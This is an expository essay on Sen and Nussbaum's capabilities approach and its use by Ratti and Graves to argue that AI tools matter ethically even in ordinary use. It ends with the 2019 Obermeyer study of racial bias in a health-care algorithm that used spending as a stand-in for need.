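# The capabilities approach to AI: effects on people's substantial freedoms and dignity

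## What the capabilities approach says about freedom and dignity

The capabilities approach is a framework in political philosophy and development economics for judging how well people live and how justly their society treats them. Its central question is "What is each person able to do and to be?" The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced the idea in a Stanford lecture, *Equality of What?* (1979), and it later shaped the United Nations' Human Development Reports, which compare countries in areas such as health and schooling. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed it into a partial theory of justice, with a list of ten freedoms that a government owes to every citizen. More recently, philosophers have used her version to judge AI tools, as Ratti and Graves do in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025). In this approach, a "capability" is a real opportunity for a person, whereas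 in AI research the word usually means something a model can do. Much of the theory concerns what makes an opportunity real.

### Why income and satisfaction do not answer the question

Governments and economists commonly measure progress by gross domestic product (GDP) per head. Nussbaum (2011), in *What Makes Life Good?*, tests that measure against the life of Vasanti, a woman in her early thirties whom she met in Ahmedabad, in Gujarat, India. Vasanti's husband gambled, drank and became abusive. She had never learned to read or write, the police did not help her, and getting a divorce was slow. She could leave because her brothers, unusually, took her in and lent her money for a sewing machine. Later the Self Employed Women's Association (SEWA), an organisation that works with poor women, helped her get a bank loan, and she repaid her brothers. Foreign investment had brought new wealth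 to Gujarat, but it was out of Vasanti's reach, so a rise in GDP per head did not mean that her own life had improved.

One problem is that average income doesn't show who gets the money. But a measure that accounted for distribution would still leave out her illiteracy and the danger she faced at home. Nussbaum (2003) points out in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* that health and education correlate poorly with national income, even after accounting for distribution.

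Equal incomes would not close the gap either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *The Capability Approach* (2011), describes Sen's example of two people with identical resources, one of whom has a disability. She must spend a good part of her money on a wheelchair to move about, so she has less for everything else she wants to do, and she can still go only where a wheelchair can go. Similarly, a pregnant woman needs more food than other women to be equally well nourished, and in a country that discourages girls from studying, teaching girls to read usually takes more resources than teaching boys. Sen (2000), in *Development as Freedom*, accepts that wealth and the ability to live as one would like are connected, but says the connection may be weak and depends heavily on other circumstances.

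Sen objects to judging people's lives by how satisfied they say they are, because people adjust their wishes to what they can expect to get. Philosophers call such wishes adaptive preferences. *Sen's Capability Approach*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes a passage from 1985 in which his examples include a landless labourer on the edge of subsistence, an overworked domestic servant and a subdued housewife. All of them come to terms with their situation, so a satisfaction survey would show little wrong. A policy of equalising satisfaction would also distribute resources oddly. If the disabled woman in Sen's case is easily pleased and her able-bodied neighbour is not, the neighbour gets the money. Sen still counts feeling happy as one valuable state among others, but he denies that it can stand in for the rest.

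### Functionings and capabilities

Sen calls the things a person actually does or is her functionings. Examples include being well nourished, voting, riding a bicycle and lying peacefully in the grass, the last of which comes from *The Central Capabilities*, the second chapter of Nussbaum's *Creating Capabilities* (2011). A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person chooses to use it. Sen illustrates the difference with two people who are not eating, one because she is starving and the other because she is fasting. They have the same functioning with respect to nutrition, but the fasting person could choose to eat and the starving person could not. A measure that recorded only functionings would count them as equally badly off.

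Capabilities also have to be judged in combination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a poor single parent who can either take a job with long hours or stay at home to look after her children, but can't do both. Her freedom depends on which functionings are open to her together, so assessing each option separately would overstate it.

Nussbaum holds that the freedom to choose has value in itself, whereas one tradition in economics values a set of options by the best use anyone can make of it. She grants that capabilities would be pointless if no one ever used them, but she thinks governments should provide the opportunity and leave the choice to the person. Her standard example is voting. The Old Order Amish, a Christian community in the United States, believe that taking part in politics is wrong. Compulsory voting would violate their convictions, but they can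 support everyone's right to vote. For the same reason, she wants governments to provide health insurance, good medical facilities and accurate health information without penalizing people who prefer to live unhealthily.

The philosopher Richard Arneson disagrees with Nussbaum about health, where he would let government push people into better habits. Nussbaum makes her own exceptions to leaving people a choice. She supports compulsory schooling because adult capabilities depend on it. She also refuses to make respect optional. In her example, a government that gave each citizen a penny to buy respectful treatment, and humiliated anyone who kept the penny, would act unacceptably even though it had offered a choice.

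The emphasis on choice creates a practical difficulty, because an observer can see what people do but has to guess what they could have done. Nussbaum (2008), in *Human Dignity and Political Entitlements*, suggests a rough check. Some people don't vote because they don't care to, but if failure to vote correlates with class, sex or race, one should look for a hidden obstacle. She similarly doubts that women who work the "double day", a full-time job followed by most of the housework and child care, have chosen to go without time to play, because the pattern is so closely tied to women's traditional subordination.

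### Basic, internal and combined capabilities

An opportunity is real only if the person has the necessary ability and her circumstances let her use it. Nussbaum distinguishes three kinds of capability, which can be illustrated with political speech. A newborn child cannot speak, but she has an innate capacity for language. Innate powers like this, which make later training possible, are basic capabilities. With care and schooling, the child learns to follow an argument, form a view of her government and put her criticism into words. That trained ability is an internal capability. If she lives under a regime that represses speech, she has the internal capability but cannot use it. Once the law protects her and she can in fact speak out, she has a combined capability, which is an internal capability together with the social, political and economic conditions in which she can choose to exercise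 it. In the *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* by Singapore's Civil Service College, Nussbaum describes this as a combination of "internal formation with external possibility". By substantial freedoms she means combined capabilities, and a just society has to secure them.

The distinction between internal and combined capabilities helps show where a society is failing. Some societies educate people and then silence them. Others let everyone take part in politics but neglect the schools and clinics that poor people need in order to do so, as Nussbaum thinks some Indian states do. The poor in those societies lack the combined capability too, because it includes the internal one. She admits that the distinction is not sharp, since people usually acquire an ability by using it and may lose it if they never get the chance.

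The idea of innate powers invites a misreading, namely that people with greater gifts deserve more. Nussbaum draws the opposite conclusion. The goal is the same for everyone, and those who need more help to reach it should get more. Nor does any single power, such as rationality, qualify a person for equal treatment. In her later view, as Nussbaum explains, full and equal dignity belongs to any child of human parents who has at least some of the basic capabilities for major human activities. This leaves out a person in a persistent vegetative state. It includes people with severe cognitive disabilities, who may need a guardian to exercise some of their rights, voting among them. (Sen uses "basic capabilities" in a different sense, for the freedom to do the few things a person needs in order to survive and escape poverty.)

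### Conversion factors

In the capabilities approach, conversion factors are the conditions that let someone turn a resource into a real opportunity. The usual example is a bicycle. Whether it gets its owner where she wants to go depends partly on personal factors, such as her physical condition and whether she ever learned to ride. It also depends on social factors, such as whether her community accepts women on bicycles, and environmental ones, such as the climate and the state of the roads. Ratti and Graves, who take part of the example from the philosopher of technology Ilse Oosterlaken, compare an owner in the Netherlands with one in a desert. The Netherlands has a network of cycle paths, so the bicycle greatly expands what its owner can do. In the desert, where there is no such network and the climate may make cycling very difficult, the same bicycle adds nothing to its owner's capabilities.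 *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) uses the Amazon forest instead of the desert and adds digital conversion factors to the usual kinds.

Satisfaction is also a poor guide to what a person is able to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person without legs who happens to find a bicycle delightful but still cannot use it for transport.

Ratti and Graves fit conversion factors into Nussbaum's scheme by counting basic and internal capabilities as personal factors, which combine with social and environmental factors to form a combined capability. This is their own interpretation, but it is useful in practice because it helps identify where a policy may fail. They imagine a law that keeps all children in school until they are eighteen. If a neighbourhood disapproves of girls who stay that long, or the terrain makes the school hard to reach, the law may not expand capabilities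 as its makers hoped. Governments can also change the conversion factors. Nussbaum approves of Chicago's programme of bicycle paths, underpasses and sheds, many of them in poorer neighbourhoods, which opened the lakeshore to poor residents and let them cycle to work.

### The ten central capabilities

People can develop countless capabilities, but few merit special protection. Nussbaum remarks that a child who is never taught to whistle "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on her head has missed nothing important, and that nobody should mourn a child's undeveloped capacity for cruelty. Both capacities probably have a basis in human nature, so the ones to nurture cannot be chosen on that basis. Choosing them requires a judgement of value, and how definite that judgement must be depends on its purpose.

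Sen's version is mainly a way of comparing the quality of people's lives, and it has no fixed list of capabilities, no threshold and no central role for dignity. He leaves the choice of which ones matter to public reasoning and democratic decision, whereas Nussbaum argues that a theory of justice must have definite content.

Her own purpose is to supply principles that could ground a constitution. She therefore looks for the freedoms so central that without them a life is not worthy of human dignity, and she finds ten:

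1. *Life*: living to the end of a human life of normal length.
2. *Bodily health*: good health, including reproductive health, with adequate food and shelter.
3. *Bodily integrity*: free movement, safety from assault and domestic violence, and choice in sex and reproduction.
4. *Senses, imagination and thought*: using one's mind with the benefit of an adequate education and with freedom of expression and worship.
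5. *Emotions*: being able to love, to grieve and to feel justified anger, without fear and anxiety stunting one's emotional growth.
6. *Practical reason*: being able to form a conception of the good and to reflect critically on how to plan one's own life. This requires protection for liberty of conscience and religious observance.
7. *Affiliation*, in two parts. (A) Being able to live with other people and in relation to them: to recognise them and show concern for them, to engage in various kinds of social interaction, and to imagine what another person's situation is like. Protecting this means protecting the institutions that nourish such ties, along with freedom of assembly and political speech. (B) Having the social bases of self-respect, so that others treat one as a being with dignity, equal in worth to everyone else, and do not humiliate one. This calls for rules against discrimination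 on grounds of race, sex, sexual orientation, ethnicity, caste, religion and national origin.
8. *Other species*: living with concern for animals, plants and the natural world.
9. *Play*: laughing, playing and enjoying recreation.
10. *Control over one's environment*, also in two parts. (A) Political: being able to take an effective part in the political choices that govern one's life, with the right to participate and protection for free speech and association. (B) Material: being able to own land and movable goods, with property rights equal to those of others; having an equal right to seek employment; and being free from unwarranted search and seizure. At work it means being able to work as a human being, which includes using practical reason and forming relationships of mutual recognition with fellow workers.

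Nussbaum describes the list as open-ended and has revised it over the years. She words the items abstractly so that each country can fill them in to suit its history. She accepts, for instance, that a free speech right that suits Germany might be too restrictive in the United States. She justifies including a freedom by arguing that it is linked to other freedoms. Her defense of play begins with the double day of paid work and housework, which cuts women off from job opportunities, politics, health and friendship. She then adds that play is itself part of a worthwhile life. For centuries, few people considered a wife's right to refuse sex crucial. The case for it connects safety inside the home with women's health and their equality as citizens and workers. Counting supporters would not have settled the matter, because unjust conditions may have distorted people's preferences.

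### How dignity works in the theory

For Nussbaum, human dignity is the equal worth of every person, and it gives each person a claim to the central capabilities. She concedes that the notion is far from clear. People can use it capriciously if they treat it as a self-evident foundation, so she makes it one of several notions that help to explain each other, alongside respect, agency and the capabilities themselves. In *Nussbaum, Kant, and the Capabilities Approach to Dignity*, Formosa and Mackenzie note that she treats the ten capabilities as ways of living a life with dignity, and uses the list to give the idea of dignity some content. The philosopher John Rawls had concluded that dignity could not ground political principles by itself. Nussbaum agrees about the bare idea of dignity, and she borrows his method of justification, reflective equilibrium, in which one checks principles and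 intuitions against each other until they fit.

Nussbaum holds that a person keeps her dignity even when society fails her, and compares it then to a promissory note whose claims nobody has met. The Stoics also believed that human worth is inalienable, but they thought it so secure that a person needs nothing from the world to be complete. They did not object to slavery, because they held that the soul is always free. Nussbaum agrees that worth is inalienable, but argues that people need food, love and education to develop their capacities, and then opportunities to use them. Unjust imprisonment is a serious harm because it stops a prisoner from using her capacities, even though her worth remains intact. Rape does not lower a woman's worth either, but it violates her dignity because it treats someone with thoughts, emotions and the power to choose as a mere tool.

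Policy changes when it aims at dignity instead of satisfaction. Many people with severe cognitive disabilities might be content without much schooling, so a government that aimed at contentment could leave them out. The court cases that opened public schools to them relied on dignity at crucial points. On this view, a school that makes no effort to develop the mind of a child with Down syndrome wrongs her, even if she is content.

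### Thresholds and tragic choices

At a minimum, justice requires an ample threshold level of all ten central capabilities for every citizen. Each individual has this claim, because a family or a state can prosper while some of its members go without. Nussbaum notes that many poor residents of Gujarat take pride in the state's development but gain little from it. Each nation sets the exact levels through its constitution, courts and legislature. Nussbaum wants levels that a country can reach with ingenuity and effort, because levels that no country could meet give no guidance and levels that are easy to meet may fall short of what dignity requires.

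For some capabilities, such as voting, an adequate level means an equal one. A system that gave women half as many votes as men would insult them even if half were enough to make them heard. With housing, a decent, ample home may be enough even if some people's homes are better than others'. Nussbaum takes no position on how to handle inequalities above the threshold. Reaching it is necessary for justice, but justice may well require more.

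The ten capabilities differ in kind, so more of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. If a government suppresses a citizen's religion, she has a claim against it even if she is well fed and secure in every other respect, and money would not settle that claim.

Sometimes a society seems unable to deliver all ten capabilities. Poor parents in Gujarat, for example, may feel that they must keep their children out of school because the family needs the children's wages to survive. Nussbaum calls such a choice tragic because every available course wrongs someone. She argues that cost-benefit analysis, which economists would use to find the best trade-off, misdescribes the choice. Losing something that justice guarantees is a distinctive kind of loss, which nobody in a fully just society would have to bear. Nussbaum thinks one option in a tragic choice can still be worse than another. In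 Aeschylus' play *Seven against Thebes*, Eteocles commits a horrible wrong in choosing to kill his brother, although the alternative, the destruction of the whole city, was clearly worse. Sen, as she reads him, holds instead that the alternatives in tragic cases cannot be ranked.

Calling a choice tragic also puts pressure on governments to stop it from recurring. The Indian state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a midday meal that more than made up for children's lost wages, and Nussbaum credits the programme with virtually wiping out illiteracy there. India's Supreme Court then required all government schools to provide the meal. Kerala is a favourable example, and Nussbaum claims only that a solution like this will usually exist if a society sets its thresholds at a reasonable level.

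### Practical reason and affiliation as organising capabilities

All ten capabilities matter in their own right, but Nussbaum gives practical reason and affiliation an "architectonic" role because they organise and pervade the others. For example, people who are well fed but have no say over their diet and health are cared for like infants, which falls short of what their dignity requires. Practical reason also organises the other capabilities because planning a life consists largely of choosing among the functionings they make possible. Nussbaum adds that people need only have the opportunity to make such choices. Someone who prefers to live under orders in an army or an authoritarian religious community has still used her freedom, and she does not lose others' respect by doing so.

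Affiliation also organises the other capabilities, because people deliberate about public policy together, as relatives, friends and fellow citizens. A policy that created jobs but ignored workplace relationships would be inadequate, as would health care that gave patients no privacy for their intimate lives. A service can therefore improve someone's health or income but do so in a way that fails her.

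### Security, fertile functioning and corrosive disadvantage

Nussbaum also takes up concepts from *Disadvantage*, by the political philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit. One is capability security, the extent to which a person can count on keeping a capability in the future. While Vasanti depended on her brothers, she had work and a place to live, but they could have called in their loan or turned her out at any time. The SEWA loan gave her opportunities that she could keep as long as she worked regularly and made the payments. In their work with new immigrants in Britain and Israel, Wolff and de-Shalit found that security about the future was overwhelmingly important to these people's ability to use and enjoy all their other capabilities.

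Security in this sense is objective, so a government that fooled people into feeling safe would not have provided it. Assessing security means asking what protects each capability from market swings and power politics. A constitution that is hard to amend offers some protection, provided that people can get to court and have good reason to trust the judges.

A fertile functioning tends to promote other capabilities. Wolff and de-Shalit give affiliation as an example, but Nussbaum complains that they do not make clear whether the benefit comes from actual relationships or from the ability to form them. She identifies access to credit as a fertile capability in Vasanti's life, because it helped Vasanti stay away from her husband, earn a living, take part in politics and form friendships. In other settings, education or land ownership may be as fertile. A corrosive disadvantage is a deprivation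 with especially large effects on other areas of life. The violence in Vasanti's marriage was one, because it endangered her health and harmed her emotional life, her ties to other people and her capacity to plan. A government with scarce resources can use both ideas to decide where to start. Nussbaum accepts that an especially fertile capability may take priority, although every citizen keeps her claim to all ten capabilities.

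## The view that AI tools matter ethically just by operating

Nussbaum's theory concerns what governments owe their citizens, but tools as well as laws affect what a person is able to do and to be. Ratti and Graves base their account of AI ethics on this fact. They argue that an AI tool, meaning software that learns from data, is ethically significant even if it works as intended and nobody misuses it. According to the philosopher Brey (2000), mainstream computer ethics focused instead on existing controversies and on how people should behave when they use computers, and paid less attention to design.

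### How technology affects capabilities

Ratti and Graves draw on Oosterlaken's *Taking a Capability Approach to Technology and Its Design* (2013) for three ways a technology can affect capabilities. The most obvious is that people build it to expand them. Oosterlaken recalls an engineer who had designed lamps for poor communities and came to think that the lamps ultimately mattered for what they let people do, such as walk to an outdoor toilet at night without fear or finish their homework after a day of looking after the family's cattle. Among AI tools, intelligent tutoring systems have a similar purpose. They can bring lessons to people who live far from a good school, which affects the central capability of senses, imagination and thought. In reproductive health, *CARE* (2026) proposes a way to use people's capabilities to measure equity in their dealings with AI.

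A technology can also change the institutions and practices around people, including people who never use it. Few patients look at a virus through a microscope, but laboratory assistants do, and health care has developed around their work in ways that improve everyone's chance of good health. Ratti and Graves mention AI tools that help decide who should get a mortgage. An applicant may never see such a tool, but her chance of owning a home, which is part of having control over her material environment, now depends partly on how the bank has organized its decisions around the tool.

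Third, a technology can change what people take a capability to be, a point Oosterlaken credits to the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. Social networking sites, for example, gave people new ways to keep in touch and also changed their idea of a meaningful relationship. Moor, in *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), expected something similar in schools. People would first ask how well computers educate and then, once computers had taken over much of the routine teaching, what education is and how much human contact it needs. Generative AI now raises that question in universities. If a student can obtain a competent essay without writing it, her teachers have to decide whether an adequate education still includes writing one unaided.

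This last effect makes a tool hard to evaluate. Suppose a social media platform gives people more contacts but also lowers what they expect of a friend. A survey of affiliation might record an improvement, much as a survey of satisfaction can miss a deprivation people have adapted to.

### The argument in four steps

Ratti and Graves reach their conclusion as follows:

1. Ethics is primarily about how people ought to live and what a good life is.
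2. Capabilities are freedoms to choose ways of living that matter to people, so they are ethically relevant by definition.
3. AI tools change people's capabilities, because they operate on a large scale and because they slowly become invisible.
4. AI tools are therefore "ethical" even when they do nothing moral or immoral.

"Ethical" in the conclusion means "having an ethical dimension", not "good". To support the third step, Ratti and Graves draw on the philosopher John Danaher's work on rule by algorithm, the idea that algorithms structure how people deal with one another. They describe AI tools as bottlenecks through which people must pass to reach many functionings. The tools also make some possibilities visible and obscure others.

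Recommender systems, which choose what people see online, provide the strongest case for this view. Suppose that the engineers only want to show people things they will like, the users are content, and nobody lies or breaks a law. A user's feed may still narrow until she no longer comes across other ideas of what to do with her life. In *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, Ratti points out that whether this confines her depends on whether she can learn offline about other ways of living. An ethics that dealt only with wrongful acts would not cover this case, but the capabilities approach would, because she can hardly choose a way of life she has never heard of.

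Oosterlaken finds a further reason to look beyond wrongful acts in Tsjalling Swierstra's criticism of what he calls the "vocabulary of self-determination" in liberal societies. People who think in these terms see new technology as morally indifferent unless it threatens someone's identifiable interests. They therefore have little to say about a choice between two harmless technologies, even if these would lead to very different lives. A road network, for example, rules out a solitary hike where the roads run, even though it doesn't force anyone to drive in a particular direction, and a city that has grown up around cars makes it harder to shop or commute by bicycle. The capabilities approach at least allows people to compare these gains and losses.

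### Refrigerators and the weather

The first step is fairly safe, although ethics also covers what people owe one another. The second is less safe because not every real opportunity matters. Ratti and Graves themselves mention the capability to become a hitman, which conflicts with human flourishing, and Sen doubted that a new brand of washing powder expands any capability worth having. So even if a tool has changed what people can do, the change may not matter ethically.

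Ratti and Graves have a reply, because they limit the ethical dimension of AI to its impact on Nussbaum's ten central capabilities. This restriction answers the hitman and washing powder examples. It also means that someone has to show, case by case, that a tool affects one of the ten, rather than establish its importance by definition. But the restriction excludes little. Oosterlaken observes that a hammer and nails merely enable a person to join timber, but joined timber can provide shelter, which is part of bodily health. Almost any tool affects a central capability through a long enough chain of this kind. Judging a tool's importance therefore also requires knowing how large the effect is and whom it reaches, which the four steps do not show.

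A refrigerator passes the test. It keeps food and medicine from spoiling, many households have one, and people rarely think about it. Ratti and Graves would probably accept this, because they say that AI affects capabilities as any other technology can. *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues* likewise treats the possibilities created by information technology as needing moral evaluation, just as those created by other technologies do. The result isn't absurd, since a family that cannot keep food fresh in a hot country is worse off in a way that should matter under Nussbaum's theory. But if the argument also covers refrigerators, it does not explain why AI should have its own ethics.

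Ratti answers in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* that the scale and invisibility of AI systems are unprecedented. In an earlier draft he wrote only that they "seem" so, which suits the evidence better, since he does not compare AI with electricity or the car. Moor offers a stronger basis for the distinction. He grants that computers are cheap and abundant, but so are pencils, and a faster can opener is still not revolutionary. He thinks computers differ in their "logical malleability", meaning that people can shape them to perform any activity they can describe as inputs, outputs and connecting logical operations. Unlike a refrigerator, which cools things, learning software can help to rank mortgage applicants, teach children and select the news, so it can affect several central capabilities at once. This explains why AI deserves more attention than refrigerators, though the difference is one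 of breadth and degree.

Moor gives less support to the claim about invisibility. He uses the term to mean that people may know what goes into a computer and what comes out but are only dimly aware of the processing in between. A student who opens a chatbot knows she is using one, even if she has no idea how it produces its answers. Moor's first examples also involve wrongdoing, such as the programmer who diverted fractions of a cent from a bank's interest payments into his own account, whereas Ratti and Graves need cases in which nobody misbehaves. The closest thing in Moor's essay is a kind of invisibility in which a program contains values that its users cannot see.

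The weather is a harder case for the argument than the refrigerator. A drought can ruin a farmer's livelihood and health, climate is one of the standard environmental conversion factors, and weather operates on a larger scale than any software. The first two steps of the argument don't exclude weather, and it is easy to write a version of the third that includes it. The natural reply is that people design, buy and install AI tools and could decide otherwise, whereas nobody designs the weather. That is true, but it makes the tools matter ethically because of people's choices, and the argument was supposed to work without appealing to human action. It is still worth defending the more modest conclusion that these choices deserve ethical scrutiny even when none of them is wrongful.

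### From "relevant" to "objectionable"

Something can be ethically relevant and entirely welcome, as a good vaccine is, so Ratti and Graves need a further standard to criticise a tool. They call an AI tool "ethically controversial" when it affects capabilities negatively. The restriction to central capabilities keeps them from objecting to every lost option. Oosterlaken discusses speed bumps, which stop drivers from speeding and give traffic authorities more control over them. Neither change concerns a central capability in itself. The bumps also make the roads safer, which protects life and bodily integrity, so the approach would favour them.

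The capabilities approach is less helpful when a tool improves one central capability and damages another. Oosterlaken reports the experience of Annemarie Mink, a designer who improved a silk-reeling machine for an Indian development organisation. The new machine dealt with safety hazards and physical problems that the old one caused for the women who used it, and the organisation put it into production. Years later, Mink questioned a requirement she had accepted without much thought, that the machine be suitable for home use. She learned that the requirement arose because villagers, mainly men, were unhappy that women worked in reeling centres. The women liked the centres because they could meet one another there. By making the machine small and light enough to take home, Mink had made it easier to keep the women at home.

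The machine was better for the women's health and probably worse for their affiliation. Since Nussbaum rules out trade-offs between central capabilities, one cannot simply add up the effects. Ratti and Graves acknowledge this, but for simplicity they consider only health in their medical example. They also say it is unclear where Nussbaum's threshold lies. Without a threshold, "negative" covers a slight loss to someone who has plenty of a capability as well as a serious loss to someone who has little. Oosterlaken suggests that Mink might have arrived at a different design if she had considered the women's capabilities from the start. That is sensible advice, but it does not settle what to do when no better design is available.

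Ratti and Graves could answer that they never meant to condemn such tools. They call a tool controversial only "in the soft sense", following the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard ethics, which helps to shape regulation, and soft ethics, which concerns what people ought to do over and above existing regulation. A controversial tool is one that its makers should discuss and perhaps redesign. This makes the step from "relevant" to "controversial" much easier to accept, but it also makes the verdict easier to ignore, since a company could agree that its tool is controversial and keep selling it.

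Oosterlaken is more careful about when a tool's failure amounts to an injustice. She calls an artefact inappropriate for a person if that person's abilities or circumstances prevent her from using it as intended. Few people would call it unjust that a car is inappropriate for a child of eight, and an atom bomb does no injustice to people who lack the skill to handle it. A public building that wheelchair users cannot enter is different, because it excludes them from part of public life and they cannot go to another one instead. She therefore suggests asking whether the artefact serves a morally important capability and whether the person has an alternative. By that test, an AI tutor that a blind pupil cannot use might be only an inconvenience if she also has a good teacher, but an injustice if the school has replaced the teacher with the software.

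### Who is answerable when no one has done wrong

If nobody has acted wrongly, it is unclear who should put things right. Oosterlaken accepts that responsibility for a technology's wider effects is very dispersed, but she thinks it a strength of the capabilities approach that it considers those effects anyway. For example, no single employer, customer or phone company created the pressures that come with mobile phones. A person may be free to throw her phone away, but she might then be unable to find or hold many kinds of job. If she keeps it, she may have to be available to her boss during her holidays.

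One reply separates blame from duty. For Nussbaum, citizens' claim to the central capabilities holds even if nobody is to blame for the shortfall. Oosterlaken discusses an example from Séverine Deneulin, a critic of Nussbaum, that shows how a government might act on such a claim. Employers prefer people who work more, so if everyone may choose to work without a break, people who want time off could find it increasingly hard to take unless the government makes some holidays compulsory. The government would then protect leisure without accusing any employer of wrongdoing. But it would also compel people to rest, which conflicts with Nussbaum's emphasis on choice. Oosterlaken thinks technologies make such conflicts worse because they increase people's dependence on what others do.

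This reply suits governments better than the people Ratti and Graves address, who are mostly developers and their companies' internal auditors. A firm that has obeyed the law and wronged nobody might ask why it should spend money on strangers' capabilities. Ratti and Graves want developers to bring ethical considerations into their daily work, but they do not derive a duty to do so from Nussbaum's theory. Part of this gap can be closed without such a derivation, because a developer who learns that her tool shuts some people out and releases it unchanged has made a decision for which others can hold her to account. Not knowing would excuse her, though perhaps not if she could easily have checked. Delft Design for Values (2025), in a booklet on the capabilities approach at a technical university, encourages this kind of checking by asking whether a design involves normative choices and, if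 so, who makes them.

### Are tools neutral?

According to the neutrality thesis, technology in itself is neither good nor bad. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, illustrates this with a knife, which one person may use to murder an innocent victim and another to peel an apple for a starving person. On this view, the knife is only an instrument and can't be judged morally. Philosophers of technology now widely reject the thesis, but it is still common in discussions of AI. An essay in OEB Insights recounts a conversation with an expert who called AI a neutral technology and concluded that the problem was misuse, not bad design or development. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies notes that the thesis comforts inventors and engineers because it seems to absolve them of responsibility for the ill effects of what they make.

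Ratti and Graves' argument does not refute the neutrality thesis. A defender of neutrality can agree that tools, including knives, change what people are able to do, but hold that the values used to judge those changes belong to people and not to the tools. Costa and Andrade reject neutrality but consider the philosopher Joseph Pitt's defence of it the best. Answering that defence requires showing that an artefact can carry values of its own. In *Artifacts and affordances*, Tollon (2021) also rejects neutrality, but he finds several shortcomings in accounts in which artefacts embody values through the properties that designers give them.

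Oosterlaken takes a middle position. An architect who chooses steps instead of a ramp seems to build in an injustice, but the fault does not lie entirely in the building, because the steps exclude someone only if that person uses a wheelchair and there is no other entrance. She finds it more promising to compare artefacts, as the philosopher Maarten Franssen does with two electric saws that cut equally well. If one is more dangerous, there is good reason to call it morally worse. This comparison works because hardly anyone disputes the value of safety. Comparing two AI tutors this way would work only if people agreed on the value of the capability in which the tutors differed.

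The argument does succeed against the expert's inference that if tools are neutral, their design can be left alone. If a tool can narrow people's freedoms in ordinary use, rules against misuse will not be enough to protect them, even if the tool has no values of its own. A legislator can accept this without first deciding whether tools can have values.

### One approach with three purposes

In *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, Ratti distinguishes several kinds of work in AI ethics and shows how the capabilities approach can serve each. One kind, which he calls "ethics and AI", compares the tasks and goals of AI systems with moral and political commitments that people already hold. His example is a 2019 United Nations road map that proposed judging AI by existing development goals and human rights, with special attention to low- and middle-income countries. This work requires expertise in law and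 in moral and political thought, but only a basic understanding of how AI systems function.

Specialists in "ethics in AI" try to build such commitments into a system's training data, its learning method and the resulting model. Alex John London and Hoda Heidari, for instance, want designers to treat AI systems as assistive technologies that bring people meaningful benefits. They therefore formalise the ideas of Sen and Nussbaum so that designers can use them. They worry that work on aligning AI with human values relies too heavily on the values of the high-income countries where its creators live. Specialists need technical skill and some knowledge of ethics. Ratti adds that they must understand how companies work, because colleagues may resist constraints that reduce profit.

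Ratti and Graves's argument belongs to the kind of ethics called "ethics of AI", which studies how AI systems and communal practices shape each other. Ratti takes the idea of a communal practice from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. In practices such as medicine, higher education and football, people cooperate to pursue goals that they value for their own sake, and they share standards about legitimate ways to reach those goals. To study how an AI system affects such a practice, one has to examine the system together with the setting in which people use it.

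Ratti uses these distinctions to defend AI ethics against some of its critics. People often complain that ethical principles are too vague to tell an engineer what to do. He replies that principles are meant to orient a community, which must then work out its own standards, and that the complaint would be fair only against someone trying to build ethics into a system. The same defence can be made of the claim that AI tools matter just by operating, because that claim is not an instruction to engineers. It is only a partial defence, since Ratti and Graves promise practical guidance as well as theory. Ratti also concedes that saying AI systems shape capabilities "does not say much", because it only restates the idea that they structure the settings in which people make choices. He thinks the approach becomes helpful only when one examines which conversion factors people need to benefit from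 a particular system, and who lacks them.

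## How an AI tool's effects on capabilities are audited and measured

Ratti and Graves ask two questions to find out who can and cannot benefit from an AI system. The first is which conversion factors the developers assume people must have to benefit. Answering it takes philosophical and sociological work, because someone has to decide which central capability the tool should expand and learn what people need for the tool to expand it. The second is how the design handles information and assumptions about those factors, which requires a technical investigation. An auditor needs both answers because a developer may know that many patients have no car and still train a model on records that leave those patients out.

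### When spending stands in for need

Ratti and Graves' main example is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs. Patients with high scores could join a care management programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

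The algorithm accurately predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year, without using race. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. In a simulation of a fairer selection, sicker Black patients below the cut-off replaced healthier White patients above it, and the Black share of patients whom the hospital would automatically select rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

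The problem came from using spending to represent need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than care for White patients, so even an accurate forecast of spending underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

Ratti and Graves interpret this as a mistake about conversion factors. Spending is a reasonable sign of need only among people who can get care when they are ill, so the developers had in effect assumed that everyone could. Ratti and Graves list health insurance among the things that access depends on, but every patient in this study was insured, so insurance cannot explain the gap, and an auditor who checked only for insurance would have passed the algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues point to distance, transport, the demands of jobs and child care, knowledge of when to seek help, discrimination,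 and distrust of the health system.

The case also suggests broadening Ratti and Graves' first question, which is about what "end users" must have, to cover everyone whose opportunities depend on the tool. The patients did not use this algorithm, and most had probably never heard of it.

Changing what the algorithm predicted strongly affected which patients it ranked as highest-risk. When the researchers trained a new model to predict total costs, 14.1% of the patients in its highest-risk group were Black, compared with 26.7% for a model that predicted chronic conditions. Doctors' judgement had corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black, against 18.3% in a simulation that followed the original scores and ignored race. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active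 chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a combination of health and cost reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758, and the researchers and the manufacturer began working on a better predictor for a future version. A better predictor changes who is offered help, but patients who couldn't get to the clinic before may still be unable to.

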